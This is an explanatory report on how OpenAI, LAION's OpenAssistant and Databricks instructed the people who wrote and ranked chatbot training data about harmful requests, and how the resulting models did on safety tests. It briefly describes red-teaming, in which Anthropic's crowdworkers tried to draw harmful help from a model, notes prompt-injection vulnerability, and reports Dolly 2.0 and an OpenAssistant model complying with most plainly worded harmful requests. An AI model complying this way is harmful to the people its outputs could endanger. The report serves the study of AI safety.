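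Other volunteers ranked the replies. LAION told them to put accuracy and helpfulness first, and to penalise replies that lacked adequate warnings or buried the answer in unnecessary detail. For a dangerous but permitted request, these rules favour a correct answer with a short warning over the same answer without one. They do not settle where to rank a refusal. LAION ranked replies that admit to not knowing below correct answers and above incorrect ones, but a refusal is not an admission of ignorance. One of the labelling questions was also whether a reply failed to engage with the user's request, which a refusal does almost by definition. A volunteer who thought a refusal was necessary could defend it as following the guidelines, but would first have to discount that question.

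Several volunteers had to rank each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many volunteers prefer each one. It then settles the most lopsided pairs first and skips any result that would contradict those already settled. Suppose two volunteers rank an answer with a warning first, an answer without one second and a refusal last, while a third ranks the refusal first, then the answer with a warning, then the one without. All three prefer the answer with a warning to the one without, and two of the three prefer each answer to the refusal, so the refusal finishes last even though the third volunteer ranked it first.

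### Votes, moderators and the Trollboard

Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues report, three volunteers reviewed each opening prompt and each reply, and a message needed a score of at least 0.6 to pass. If that score is the share of favourable reviews, two out of three would be enough. The settings varied during the project, so these figures do not apply to every message.

Volunteers always gave opening prompts and assistant replies the full set of labels. They gave later user messages the full set only about one time in ten, and otherwise answered just the mandatory questions. So they would usually have checked a harmful request less thoroughly if it came later in a conversation than if it opened one.

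The website also had automatic rules. It deleted a reply with more than four red flags, and it abandoned the whole tree if the flagged message was the opening prompt. It halted a tree when more than 25 people had skipped replying to a message. That last rule could have removed disturbing prompts that volunteers preferred not to answer, even if nobody had decided that the prompts broke a guideline, and the dataset would have lost possible refusals.

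Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, at their own discretion. Volunteers reported messages through the website or on Discord, and LAION told them to ask on Discord if they were unsure whether something broke a rule. To find troublemakers, moderators used a page called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective in making up for having few moderators and many users. Moderators still had to read the messages, though, because a user could rank high for being unpopular rather than for misconduct.

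Volunteers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly, and lost points when others voted the replies down or agreed that they were spam. The reply form also had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages, although LAION told volunteers to keep replies concise and not to rank them by length. Refusals are usually short, and volunteers who valued helpfulness might rank them low, so writing one was probably not a good way to climb the leaderboard.

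The Detoxify comparison mentioned earlier covered 3,422 deleted and 71,359 retained messages. The averages in all six categories were:

| Category | Deleted | Retained | Deleted relative to retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% | 4.7 times |
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% | 3.4 times |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% | 4.0 times |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% | 2.9 times |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% | 5.4 times |
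| Sexually explicit | 1.390% | 0.177% | 7.9 times |

Deleted messages scored higher than kept messages in every Detoxify category, with the largest gap for sexually explicit language. This is consistent with moderators reviewing messages labelled as sexual content, even though the writing rules did not forbid all of it. Deleted messages made up less than 5% of the sample, and the messages that stayed account for about 82% of the total toxicity score. Much of that 82% comes from the small scores Detoxify gives to ordinary text, so it does not mean that most toxic messages were kept.

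A more serious limit of the comparison is that Detoxify detects hostile or explicit language. A polite question about making a weapon, followed by a polite and accurate answer, would score close to zero whether moderators deleted or kept them. The figures are therefore evidence that moderation removed some offensive language, but they are almost no evidence of how well volunteers enforced the rules on dangerous information. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content may remain in the dataset and recommend using their models only for academic research.

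### The filter for ChatGPT's phrases

LAION forbade volunteers to paste in text from ChatGPT. The project banned people caught doing so and deleted their contributions. It searched automatically for phrases such as "as a large language model". But on high-risk topics, LAION also required volunteers to tell the user that the assistant might be wrong because it was a language model. Volunteers who used the most obvious wording for this warning risked having their messages removed as ChatGPT text.

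The risk depended on small differences in wording. LAION's guideline has "as a language model", which lacks the word "large" and so would not match the phrase that Kilcher and colleagues quote. But they give that phrase only as an example and do not print the full list. Volunteers could also down-vote a reply just for sounding like ChatGPT, since the project encouraged them to vote on one another's messages partly to weed out generic text.

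LAION's sample replies avoid the problem by leaving out the caveat that a language model can make mistakes. The reply about the broken leg warns that the advice is no substitute for medical care, but doesn't include the caveat. It is also missing from the reply about fractal wood burning and the list of countries that offer assisted suicide, although law and medicine are both high-risk topics. A volunteer who learned from these examples would have written warnings about the activity but not about the assistant. Those replies would have passed the filter, while replies that followed the written rule more closely were more likely to be deleted.

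## What did Databricks tell its employees?

Databricks gave its employees firm rules about where their text could come from. These rules served its aim of making a dataset that businesses could use without breaking OpenAI's terms. Neither its general instructions nor its launch post covered what employees should do with a harmful request.

### What employees wrote

Databricks described the contest in its post launching Dolly 2.0 on 12 April 2023, which Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023) translates into Japanese. The company wanted to match the number of demonstrations used to train InstructGPT, though at first it doubted it could collect even 10,000. It offered prizes to the top 20 writers and published a new leaderboard every night. Within a week it had more than 15,000 records. Mike Conover, one of Dolly's engineers, told the podcast Latent Space that his team used Google Forms and that Ghodsi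 emailed thousands of staff twice a day to urge them on.

Databricks described seven tasks in the launch post:

- answering open questions, such as why people like comedy films or what the capital of France is;
- answering closed questions from a supplied text, such as the ratio of protons to neutrons from a paragraph about atoms;
- extracting names, measurements and other facts from a Wikipedia paragraph;
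- summarising a Wikipedia passage;
- brainstorming, for example about what to do with friends at the weekend;
- classifying things, for example as animal, mineral or vegetable;
- creative writing, such as a poem or a love letter.

The eighth category was free-form, so employees could also write something that fitted none of these tasks.

Some of the tasks left little room for harm. An employee could choose a Wikipedia article about a massacre, but the summary would only restate the article. Other tasks were less restrictive. The question about the neighbour's lock could easily have come up as an open question, and an employee could have brainstormed ways to shoplift or written a cruel poem. The general instructions did not settle whether the employee should comply, warn or refuse in such cases.

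### The rules about sources

Databricks told employees not to take information from any website except Wikipedia, which they could use only for some categories. It also banned using generative AI to write instructions or responses. In the launch post, it explained that every answer had to be original because text copied from ChatGPT or the web would contaminate the dataset.

An employee who followed the ban could not paste in one of ChatGPT's refusals, so any refusal in the records should be something a person wrote. ChatGPT may still have influenced the writing. Conover said that many answers were in the style people wanted from an assistant, because so many of them had used ChatGPT and formed opinions about it. Employees who had seen it turn down requests might have copied that too, but Conover did not mention refusals.

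Halfway through the project, Databricks let employees answer questions that their colleagues had written. They had to rephrase the question first, and could choose only questions that they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. The second rule was about accuracy, but it also made it easy for employees to skip the lock question. If everyone skipped it, the dataset would contain neither the question nor a refusal. Employees could also reword the question to be about the lock on their own front door, and the published record would then look harmless.

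Before this change, employees apparently wrote both the request and the response in each record. To produce a refusal, an employee would have had to invent a harmful request just to turn it down, and few people are likely to do that unless asked.

Databricks gave each employee a brief description of the task and some examples of typical prompts. The examples probably influenced what they wrote at least as much as the description did, since someone who has just read a question about comedy films is likely to write a similar one. All the examples in the launch post are harmless.

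### Could there have been an unpublished rule?

Databricks published no rule, but it may still have given employees one. It could have put a line about offensive content on the Google Forms, in the guideline for a single category or in one of Ghodsi's emails. It may also have relied on its ordinary rules of conduct for anything employees write at work.

When the hosts of Latent Space asked Conover whether the leaderboard had led to any mischief, he came closest to describing what employees were told. He replied that "you can just ask people like be helpful", though some always take it too far. He thought his colleagues had done the right thing because it was their own company and they wanted the model to be useful. Databricks may really have given "be helpful" as an instruction, or Conover may have been summarizing its attitude. He was also talking about people gaming a contest, so his answer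 is weak evidence about dangerous requests.

### What may have taken the place of a rule

Most people know not to send their employer a racist joke, even if nobody tells them. The organisers ranked the writers, so they could presumably see who had sent each record, and employees had reason to be careful. Conover said a few people contributed heavily, but not to the extent one would expect from a project open to the whole internet. The tasks also rarely called for anything harmful.

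This explanation is an inference, and it works better for offensive material than for dangerous information. An employee might be embarrassed to submit an obscene story but see nothing wrong with explaining how to pick a lock or which household chemicals react violently. A writer guided only by good manners would not know whether to add a warning to such an answer or how much detail to include.

Databricks may also have thought that a rule was unnecessary for its customers. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that guardrails mattered less to Dolly's users because most of them had specific business uses in mind, whereas anyone can use ChatGPT. This makes sense for a program that summarises a company's own documents, but less so for a customer-service chatbot, which has to deal with whatever the public types. Databricks also released the model for anyone to download, so it could not limit Dolly to the uses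 Ghodsi described. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, warned that Dolly's replies could be rude, toxic and offensive, and advised businesses to add their own safeguards.

### What Databricks claimed about the records

The *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, Databricks' documentation for the largest version of Dolly 2.0, says that to the company's knowledge the 15,000 records contain no obscenity, intellectual property or identifying information about private people. Databricks acknowledges that the records may contain typos and factual errors, and may reflect biases found in Wikipedia and the interests of its employees.

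The claim about obscenity would not rule out politely worded instructions for poisoning someone. The claim about intellectual property is also loosely worded, because the records include Wikipedia passages whose copyright Databricks credits to Wikipedia's editors. Databricks probably meant that nothing in the records would prevent commercial use. These claims look more like general assurances than the results of a formal audit.

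In VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*, Ghodsi defended the quality of the dataset by saying, "We looked over all the answers." That was feasible even on a tight schedule, since at one minute per record, ten people could review 15,000 records in a little over three working days. But Ghodsi did not explain what the reviewers were looking for or what they did with a bad answer.

The reviewers don't seem to have been strict about quality. In one record, an employee asks why mobile phones are bad for people, and the whole answer is "We are always engaged one phone which is not good." After publication, Databricks removed records in which the instruction and the response were identical, and stripped out Wikipedia's reference marks. The reviewers may still have caught offensive material, which is easier to spot than a duplicated sentence, but neither correction dealt with harm.

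Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, also edited the records and published a corrected edition, *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-en*. Its annotators could rewrite the instruction, the accompanying text and the response. Argilla told them to make sure that the response matched the task category and made sense for the instruction. Under that guidance, an annotator could leave a dangerous answer in place if it was a sensible answer to the question, or replace a refusal with an answer because a refusal didn't match a category such as brainstorming. The original records are therefore a better source for what Databricks employees wrote.

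### Databricks' warnings about the model

Databricks built Dolly 2.0 on Pythia, a family of base models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Most of the Pile comes from the public internet, and Databricks warns that it contains material many users would find objectionable. The company expects Dolly to reproduce some of this, "potentially overtly" when a user explicitly asks for such material, and sometimes subtly, through biased or harmful associations.

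Databricks in effect warned users that the model might comply with harmful requests. The warning mentions GPT-J, the base model of the first Dolly, instead of Pythia, the base model of Dolly 2.0. It still applies to Dolly 2.0 because EleutherAI trained both base models on the Pile.

Databricks attributes the risk to the base model's training text, but fine-tuning may have increased it. A base model asked for a racist joke might produce a forum argument about racist jokes, whereas Dolly had learned to follow instructions and so was more likely to write the joke. InstructGPT was similarly more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be offensive. Employees could therefore have made the model easier to misuse even if they wrote only harmless records.

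Conover thought that a model needs to see a behaviour demonstrated before it will reproduce it. For example, his team had found that models fine-tuned on short answers gave short answers, so he thought Dolly needed to see a full, thoughtful explanation of how to build a campfire before it would write one. If refusals work the same way, employees would have had to write some for Dolly to learn to refuse, and Databricks didn't ask for any in its published instructions.

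The model card ends its list of limitations with a commitment to keep developing "helpful, honest and harmless" AI. This commitment concerns the company's future research and would not have helped an employee decide how to answer the lock question.

In the launch post, Databricks argued that a broad community should work on bias and AI safety, instead of leaving them to a few large companies. Conover also argued for publishing models and data, so that experts on ethics and security can study how a system works without having to trust its maker. This openness is an advantage over InstructGPT, whose demonstrations outsiders cannot inspect. But people who download Dolly right after its release don't get any improvements that outsiders might make later.

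### Two models called Dolly

The instructions to employees could have affected only the second of the two models that Databricks called Dolly, Dolly 2.0. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) announced the first in *Hello Dolly* on 24 March 2023, 19 days before Dolly 2.0. They had fine-tuned it on the dataset that the Stanford team had built for its own model, Alpaca.

| | First Dolly | Dolly 2.0 |
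|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 March 2023 | 12 April 2023 |
| Base model | GPT-J | Pythia |
| Size in parameters | 6 billion | 12 billion, with smaller versions of 6.9 and 2.8 billion |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 52,000 | About 15,000 |
| Who wrote the replies | OpenAI's models | Databricks employees |
| Permitted use | Research only | Research and commercial |

Databricks employees wrote none of the examples used to train the first Dolly. If the model refuses a request, it may have learned to do so from refusals that OpenAI's models wrote for the Alpaca dataset. Conover and colleagues warned that the first Dolly could sometimes give offensive or toxic responses, and urged users to exercise good judgment when building on it.

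Databricks tested the first Dolly and the 12-billion-parameter Dolly 2.0 on seven benchmarks, mostly of common sense, science and reading. Dolly 2.0 had the lower combined score, 0.568 against 0.583. Databricks suspected that the difference came from the content and size of the two fine-tuning datasets, but thought the question needed more study. None of the benchmarks measured whether the models refused harmful requests.

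Researchers who test these models for harmful answers sometimes write only "Dolly", but readers need the version to match the results to a set of instructions. Databricks published the first model as dolly-v1-6b and the others as dolly-v2-3b, dolly-v2-7b and dolly-v2-12b. If a test gives only a size, 6 billion parameters means the first Dolly, and 3, 7 or 12 billion means Dolly 2.0.

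## How would the three sets of rules treat the same request?

Comparing how the rules apply to five requests, from an everyday medical question to instructions for a weapon, shows differences that are hard to see when reading each set separately. Each request gets two verdicts under the InstructGPT rules, because OpenAI put helpfulness first in training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation.

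All five requests could have reached OpenAI's labelers. OpenAI removed personal information from the customer prompts it used for training, discarded duplicates and took at most about 200 prompts from each organisation, but it describes no filter for harmful requests. Databricks published no restrictions either, and only OpenAssistant published rules about which prompts to keep out.

### Combining two common medicines

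If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol, an OpenAI labeler producing training data should favour a direct answer, since a reply that only sends the user to a pharmacist is less helpful. An evaluator would usually agree, because a correct answer is also truthful and harmless.

The two priority orders can lead to different choices when the direct answer contains a mistake. If one reply is detailed but slightly misstates the maximum dose, and the other only recommends asking a pharmacist, an evaluator should prefer the second, because OpenAI's exception for much more helpful replies excluded medical advice. A labeler who put helpfulness first could have preferred the detailed reply.

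OpenAssistant's reviewers would accept the question, which is typical of what people ask a search engine or a specialist. The reply should answer it and add the warnings that LAION required on high-risk topics. The answer might take one sentence and the warnings three. One careful volunteer would write out every warning, and another would shorten them to a clause. Rankers could mark down either reply, because they had to penalise both inadequate warnings and unnecessary detail.

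Databricks gave its employees no instructions about warnings, and its rules on sources made a safe answer harder to write. LAION told volunteers to give only information that credible sources had verified, but a Databricks employee could not take the answer from a medical website and so might have had to rely on memory or skip the question. Databricks adopted this rule for commercial reasons, but it could have made a medical answer less reliable.

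### How lock picking works

If the user doesn't mention a neighbour's door, all three sets of rules lead to an explanation. Even an InstructGPT evaluator who worried about burglars could prefer the explanation, which is much more helpful than a refusal, probably only slightly more harmful, and outside the high-stakes domains OpenAI listed.

OpenAssistant's volunteers could still disagree about how much to explain. LAION told them not to give incomplete information unless the user asked for it, so one volunteer might describe the whole technique. Another might explain the principle but leave out the steps, as LAION did in its example about burning patterns into wood with electricity. A third might ask whether the user wants to understand locks or open one, because volunteers had to clarify unclear requests before answering, though a strict reviewer could call that question evasive. The guidelines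 also leave open whether lock picking is a high-risk topic, and so whether the reply needs a warning.

A Databricks employee who knew how locks work could write as much or as little as they liked.

### A joke demeaning an ethnic group

Labelers producing InstructGPT's training data had two instructions that conflict here. They were told to put helpfulness first, which favours writing the joke, but also to watch for biased or toxic language. One labeler could write the joke because the user asked for it, while another could decline, or offer a joke that demeans nobody, because labelers still had to watch for bias even though helpfulness came first. It is unclear from the published descriptions which labeler was right.

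OpenAI's evaluators had firmer guidance. They could excuse sexual or violent content if the user had asked for it, but OpenAI made no such allowance for denigrating a group. A labeler could still try the other exception, since a joke is low-stakes and much more helpful than a refusal, but it would apply only if demeaning an ethnic group were just "slightly" harmful. OpenAI probably did not think so, because its evaluation form had a separate question about denigrating a protected class.

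How an OpenAssistant volunteer should respond depends on which text they treat as a rule. Under the list for reply writers, they should write a lawful joke, such as the one about women drivers. But Kilcher and colleagues describe the hate speech label as one test of whether a message follows the guidelines, which would justify a refusal.

The same disagreement affects whether reviewers accept the prompt. A reviewer has reason to reject the request as one that forces a refusal only if they think the rules forbid the joke. Reviewers also had to set aside their personal beliefs, so one who found the joke repugnant would need to rely on the label instead.

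Databricks would have counted the joke as creative writing, and only an employee's sense of what is acceptable at work could have stopped them from writing it.

### Pill doses for someone who sounds suicidal

In this case a user writes that nobody would miss them, then asks how many sleeping pills would be dangerous. Two OpenAI labelers could both put helpfulness first and still write different replies, because they had to consider what the user wanted but hadn't said. One could conclude that the user wants a number, and the other that someone who mentions being missed wants a reason to stay alive.

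The order of priorities for evaluators is much clearer. The question concerns medicine and possibly therapy, so evaluators could not excuse a dangerous reply because it was helpful. A bare "I can't help with that" would withhold the number, but evaluators could still mark it as failing to discourage self-harm. The best reply under these instructions withholds the number and tries to help the person.

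OpenAssistant's guidelines fit this request better than they fit the other four requests. Under them, a volunteer should withhold the dose, express concern and offer a crisis line. LAION generally told volunteers not to ask for personal information, but it let them ask for relevant details such as the user's country, which the assistant needs to find the right number.

Two of the rules still conflict. On medical questions, volunteers had to explain the potential dangers, and the main danger of a sleeping pill is taking too many. A volunteer who followed that rule fully would state the dose, which the self-harm rule did not allow. The worked example about assisted suicide suggests that the self-harm rule should take priority.

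The prompt is less certain to be accepted, because reviewers could disagree about whether offering a crisis line is more than a refusal.

Most Databricks employees would have had reason to skip a colleague's question they could not answer reliably. But if a pharmacist on staff had given the correct number from memory, the reply would have broken none of Databricks' published rules.

### Instructions for a weapon

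OpenAI's two orders of priority differ most when a user asks how to build a weapon. The training order favours a reply that explains how, although a labeler who had learned to watch for harmful outputs might refuse anyway. Under the evaluation order, labelers should prefer the refusal, because the harm is too great for the exception to apply.

OpenAssistant's reviewers would probably reject the request, since most people would consider a refusal the only acceptable reply. If they accepted it, the writer would have to consider the law in Germany, the UK, the USA and their own country. If publishing the instructions were legal in the three named countries but illegal in Brazil, a volunteer in Brazil would have to refuse, while an American could write them without breaking this rule.

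If the text were lawful everywhere, a refusal would depend on whether the text counted as "encouraging" violence. The meaning of that word is unsettled, and a volunteer who read it narrowly would have to answer the request. Few volunteers would have accepted that result, and Kilcher and colleagues clearly did not intend it, since they describe denying such requests.

Databricks published nothing that would stop an employee from writing the instructions, and nothing that would tell an employee how to refuse.

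### The rules side by side

The table separates InstructGPT's two orders of priority. "None published" means that the organisation may have given its writers a rule privately.

| | InstructGPT, training data | InstructGPT, final evaluation | OpenAssistant | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are harmful prompts allowed in? | No ban published | No ban published | Not if the text is illegal, attempts a jailbreak or forces a refusal | No ban published |
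| What is the default reply? | Do what the user wants | Evaluators write no replies, but usually prefer the more truthful and harmless one | Answer, with warnings on high-risk topics | Answer in a way that suits the task |
| Who decides when help and harm conflict? | The labeler, with helpfulness ranked first and researchers settling hard cases | The labeler, using OpenAI's test for exceptions | The writer, then other volunteers and moderators | The employee |
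| What do reviewers reward? | Helpfulness first | Truthfulness and harmlessness first | Accuracy and helpfulness, with adequate warnings | No criteria published |
| What standard defines harm? | None published in full; labelers watched for biased or toxic language | A list of harms | The law of several countries, plus a short list | None published |

OpenAI's list covers lawful cruelty, such as the joke, but an evaluator has to judge how serious the harm is. OpenAssistant's legal standard looks more objective, but it leaves out much that people would call harmful, and few volunteers would know the law on weapons manuals in their own country and three others. OpenAssistant also gave reply writers a list, but it was much shorter than OpenAI's.

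### How Anthropic and Hugging Face instructed their raters

Two projects from the same period did even less to define harm. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, rather than writing example replies themselves.

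Anthropic gave workers two separate tasks. In one, they asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training then favoured the reply they rejected. If a red-teamer asked for the weapon and saw one refusal and one set of instructions, they would pick the instructions, and the model would learn to prefer the refusal without anyone having to write a rule about when to refuse.

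The medicine question shows the drawback of dividing the work this way. A worker doing the helpfulness task would choose a direct answer over advice to see a pharmacist, but a red-teamer might pick the same answer as the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of choice did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A model trained on a mixture learned to be helpful where appropriate while favouring polite refusals of harmful requests. OpenAI had told labelers which value came first, whereas Anthropic relied on the mixture of data, which had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming.

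The workers' idea of harm may have differed from Anthropic's. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. That figure covers helpfulness too, so agreement about harm alone could be higher or lower. The data also did not represent a wide public. At one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of it, and Anthropic had chosen which of them to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. Bai and colleagues later regretted asking red-teamers to choose the worse reply, because the conversations kept moving in a harmful direction, and they advised others to have workers choose the better one.

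*HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted by the GitHub user jareddk, includes what may be the instructions for Anthropic's helpfulness task. The instructions do not name a project, but they warn workers that "lying isn't helpful", a phrase that Bai and colleagues report using. They tell workers to choose the most helpful and honest reply and never mention harm. The post also includes sample conversations for a model to imitate. In one, a user describes three weeks of tingling in the left hand, and the assistant admits that it has no medical training, asks questions and lists symptoms that call for emergency care. This is close to what OpenAssistant wanted on medical questions, although jareddk's prompt also describes an assistant that does not let caution interfere too much with being useful.

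Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, put even more weight on helpfulness. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, its researcher Lambert (2023) asked raters only which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, on a scale from 1 to 8, and defined "helpful" as whatever the rater personally found more useful. A rater who enjoyed the ethnic joke should therefore score it above a refusal, and one who was offended could score it below one. Raters could skip tasks on subjects they did not know, but Lambert did not offer this option for requests that disturbed them.

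Lambert notes that he based his instructions partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, and he links to the evaluation document. That document put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, but he kept neither. He told raters to think about which reply they would prefer to get from the chatbot, a question very similar to one OpenAI had suggested only for borderline cases. His instructions are therefore closer to the order of priorities OpenAI used for its training data than to the order in the evaluation document.

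Other teams may have borrowed from OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls them a popular example of the detailed documents that buyers and sellers of training data agree on. Anyone who treated them as a record of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT would get the order of priorities backwards.

Hugging Face also paid people to write demonstrations for *No Robots* (2023), a dataset of 10,000 instructions and replies modelled on InstructGPT's. Lambert is one of the dataset's creators. Hugging Face does not appear to have published the instructions it gave the writers. In the dataset's documentation, the sections on how the annotators worked, on sensitive information and on known limitations contain only a placeholder asking for more information. In *Additional information detailing the creation of the dataset*, a post on the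 dataset's discussion page, davodavo asked how the annotators had selected prompts and what quality checks they had used. Nobody had replied there as of November 2025. Lambert's comparison instructions don't fill this gap, because they cover how to judge replies but not how to write them.

The choice of tasks is better documented. Hugging Face matched the mix of requests from OpenAI's customers almost exactly. In both, 45.6% of prompts ask the model to generate text and 12.4% are open questions. The main change is that coding replaces OpenAI's "other" category. None of the ten categories is for harmful requests or refusals. As with Dolly 2.0, any of them could still include a harmful request, so finding out how the writers handled one would require reading the records.

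## How did the resulting open models answer harmful requests?

Databricks and OpenAssistant released their models for anyone to download, so outsiders could test them with harmful requests. In November 2023, Dolly 2.0 gave unsafe replies to 69 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and an OpenAssistant model gave unsafe replies to 60. These figures measure compliance fairly well, but not how often either model refused or whether the OpenAssistant model added the warnings that LAION wanted.

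### The models and their training data

Databricks built Dolly 2.0 on Pythia and reports no fine-tuning data other than its employees' records.

OpenAssistant's models are harder to trace. Kilcher and colleagues give results for five of them. One is built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the same base as the largest Dolly 2.0. Two are built on the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and two on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, a Meta model whose licence did not allow commercial use. One of the LLaMA models also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings.

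The project trained one of its two Falcon models only on the top-ranked conversations, and the other on a mixture of OpenAssistant's data and five other datasets, about 88,400 examples in total. OpenAssistant's 29,899 examples made up a third of the mixture. About a fifth came from the data behind Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations in which language models had written the replies. About a sixth, 14,250 examples, came from records written by Databricks employees. The remaining 27,000 or so covered programming, school mathematics and questions about Wikipedia.

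This model therefore learned from OpenAssistant's volunteers, who had detailed guidelines, from Databricks employees, who had no published harmlessness rule, and from about 17,000 Vicuna conversations. OpenAssistant had banned volunteers from pasting in chatbot text and had deleted messages with ChatGPT's typical phrases, but it deliberately added chatbot replies to this mixture. If some of those replies were refusals, the model could have learned to refuse from a chatbot rather than from a volunteer.

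Kilcher and colleagues print the full mixture only for this Falcon model, and refer readers to the project's code and Hugging Face pages for more. Without knowing a model's mixture, readers cannot conclude that the volunteers alone account for how it answers a harmful request.

### A claim of consistency

Kilcher and colleagues report "a high degree of consistency" between the trained models' outputs and the guidelines in their validation experiments. They add that developers could still put filters around the models.

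The paper gives no measurements to support the claim. Kilcher and colleagues do not say which models they checked, how many replies they read or how they decided that a reply was consistent. Their published scores cover reading and common sense, general chat as judged by another language model, a collection of tests from OpenAI, and programming. They also published a small test of one model's political leanings, which they call very preliminary, but no similar test of how the models answer harmful requests.

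The same paper warns that the released models may behave unsafely and are probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Kilcher and colleagues urge researchers to investigate any model's safety before using it.

The claim and the warning could both be true, because most of the guidelines have nothing to do with harm. LAION's list for reply writers has 26 main rules, and only about six concern dangerous topics, illegal text, violence, self-harm or other people's private information. The rest cover things like politeness, paragraph breaks, jargon and typing errors. A model could follow 20 of the 26 rules and still explain how to make a bomb, and someone reading a sample of its ordinary conversations would find it highly consistent with the guidelines.

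### Plainly worded harmful requests

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested models on requests that almost any application should refuse. It has 100 English prompts, 20 in each of five areas of harm. Half are questions, such as whether to start a Ponzi scheme, and the rest are commands, such as to write an effective phishing email. The prompts contain no tricks to get around a model's training, so a model that fails on them would probably fail on subtler requests too.

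The researchers sent the prompts to 15 models, 11 of them open, through the companies' own services or a hosting service called Replicate. They set the models to reply with almost no randomness. Three trained annotators judged whether each reply was unsafe, following written guidelines instead of their own opinions. All three agreed on 92% of the replies, and the majority decided the rest.

The table gives the number of unsafe replies from the two models with 12 billion parameters:

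| Area of harm | Prompts | OpenAssistant | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Illegal and highly regulated items | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Physical harm | 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Scams and fraud | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 69 |

These were the two worst results of the 15. The next worst model gave 50 unsafe replies, and Meta's Llama 2 gave none. Vidgen and colleagues also tested a version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, which gave one unsafe reply. Falcon's own creators had fine-tuned that version, so the result does not show how OpenAssistant's Falcon models would have behaved.

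The OpenAssistant model did slightly better than Dolly 2.0, but the gap is only weak evidence of a real difference. If each model had answered its own random set of 100 prompts, a gap of nine or more would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Both models answered the same prompts, so a better test would compare them prompt by prompt. That requires the replies, which Vidgen and colleagues share only on request because of their content.

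The results are strong evidence against the claim of consistency, at least for the OpenAssistant model. LAION's worked examples were clearest about self-harm, yet the model gave unsafe replies to half the prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. LAION also told volunteers never to write anything that encouraged paedophilia, but the model gave unsafe replies to 13 of the 20 prompts about child abuse.

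Some of the other unsafe replies, such as a neutral answer about where people buy illegal drugs, may have followed the guidelines as written. But Kilcher and colleagues describe an assistant that denies or discourages requests for illegal content, and a model that helped with 16 of 20 prompts about scams does not fit that description.

Vidgen and colleagues also ran the test with an added instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content. Across all 15 models, the share of unsafe replies fell from 25% to 16%, but Dolly 2.0's unsafe replies rose from 69 to 73. That increase could easily be noise, but in this test a developer could not have relied on the instruction to make Dolly safe.

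### What counted as safe

The OpenAssistant model refused at most 40 requests and Dolly 2.0 at most 31. These are the numbers of replies that Vidgen and colleagues labelled as not unsafe, which could include replies other than refusals.

A reply also passed if it explained why the request was dangerous, offered the user support or warned of the consequences. Confused or irrelevant replies passed too, as did some that repeated the prompt. A few replies passed even though the model complied, because the answer was too poor to help anyone. For example, Flan-T5, a small Google model, answered the request for a bomb by saying you can make one by mixing a few chemicals.

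This favours weak models, and Dolly 2.0 was weak. Databricks' *Dolly*, the page that accompanies the model's code, lists complicated sentences, factual accuracy and open-ended questions among the things the model struggles with. Some of Dolly 2.0's 31 passing replies may therefore have been failed attempts to help, though the short, simple prompts in this test would have been among the easiest for it to follow.

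A reply with a warning could be counted as safe or unsafe, because Vidgen and colleagues list warning the user among the features of safe replies but also treat a reply as unsafe if it helps someone cause harm. If a model explained how to write a phishing email and added that fraud is a crime, its reply would presumably count as unsafe, because the warning does not make the explanation less useful to a fraudster. The published totals do not separate unsafe replies with a warning from those without one.

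The annotators had to read the replies to judge them, which was slow. Vidgen and colleagues also ran all 3,000 replies through the Perspective API, the program OpenAI had used to score InstructGPT's toxicity. It identified only 18% of the 608 unsafe replies and none of those about physical harm. Like Detoxify, it misses harm that is politely worded.

### Toxic language

Toxicity scores are more useful when the harm is in the language itself, as with the joke demeaning an ethnic group. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same LLaMA base models, each on one dataset. They then measured how much of the models' output was toxic on ToxiGen, a test that prompts a model to produce hateful text about different groups of people.

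Their comparison avoids a problem with comparing released models, which can differ in base model, size and training mixture. It also includes the Alpaca dataset, which Databricks had used for the first Dolly. The percentages of toxic output were:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Databricks employees' records | 72.1% | 78.9% |
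| Alpaca | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| Four human-written datasets combined | 51.8% | 76.9% |
| ShareGPT | 5.5% | 2.5% |

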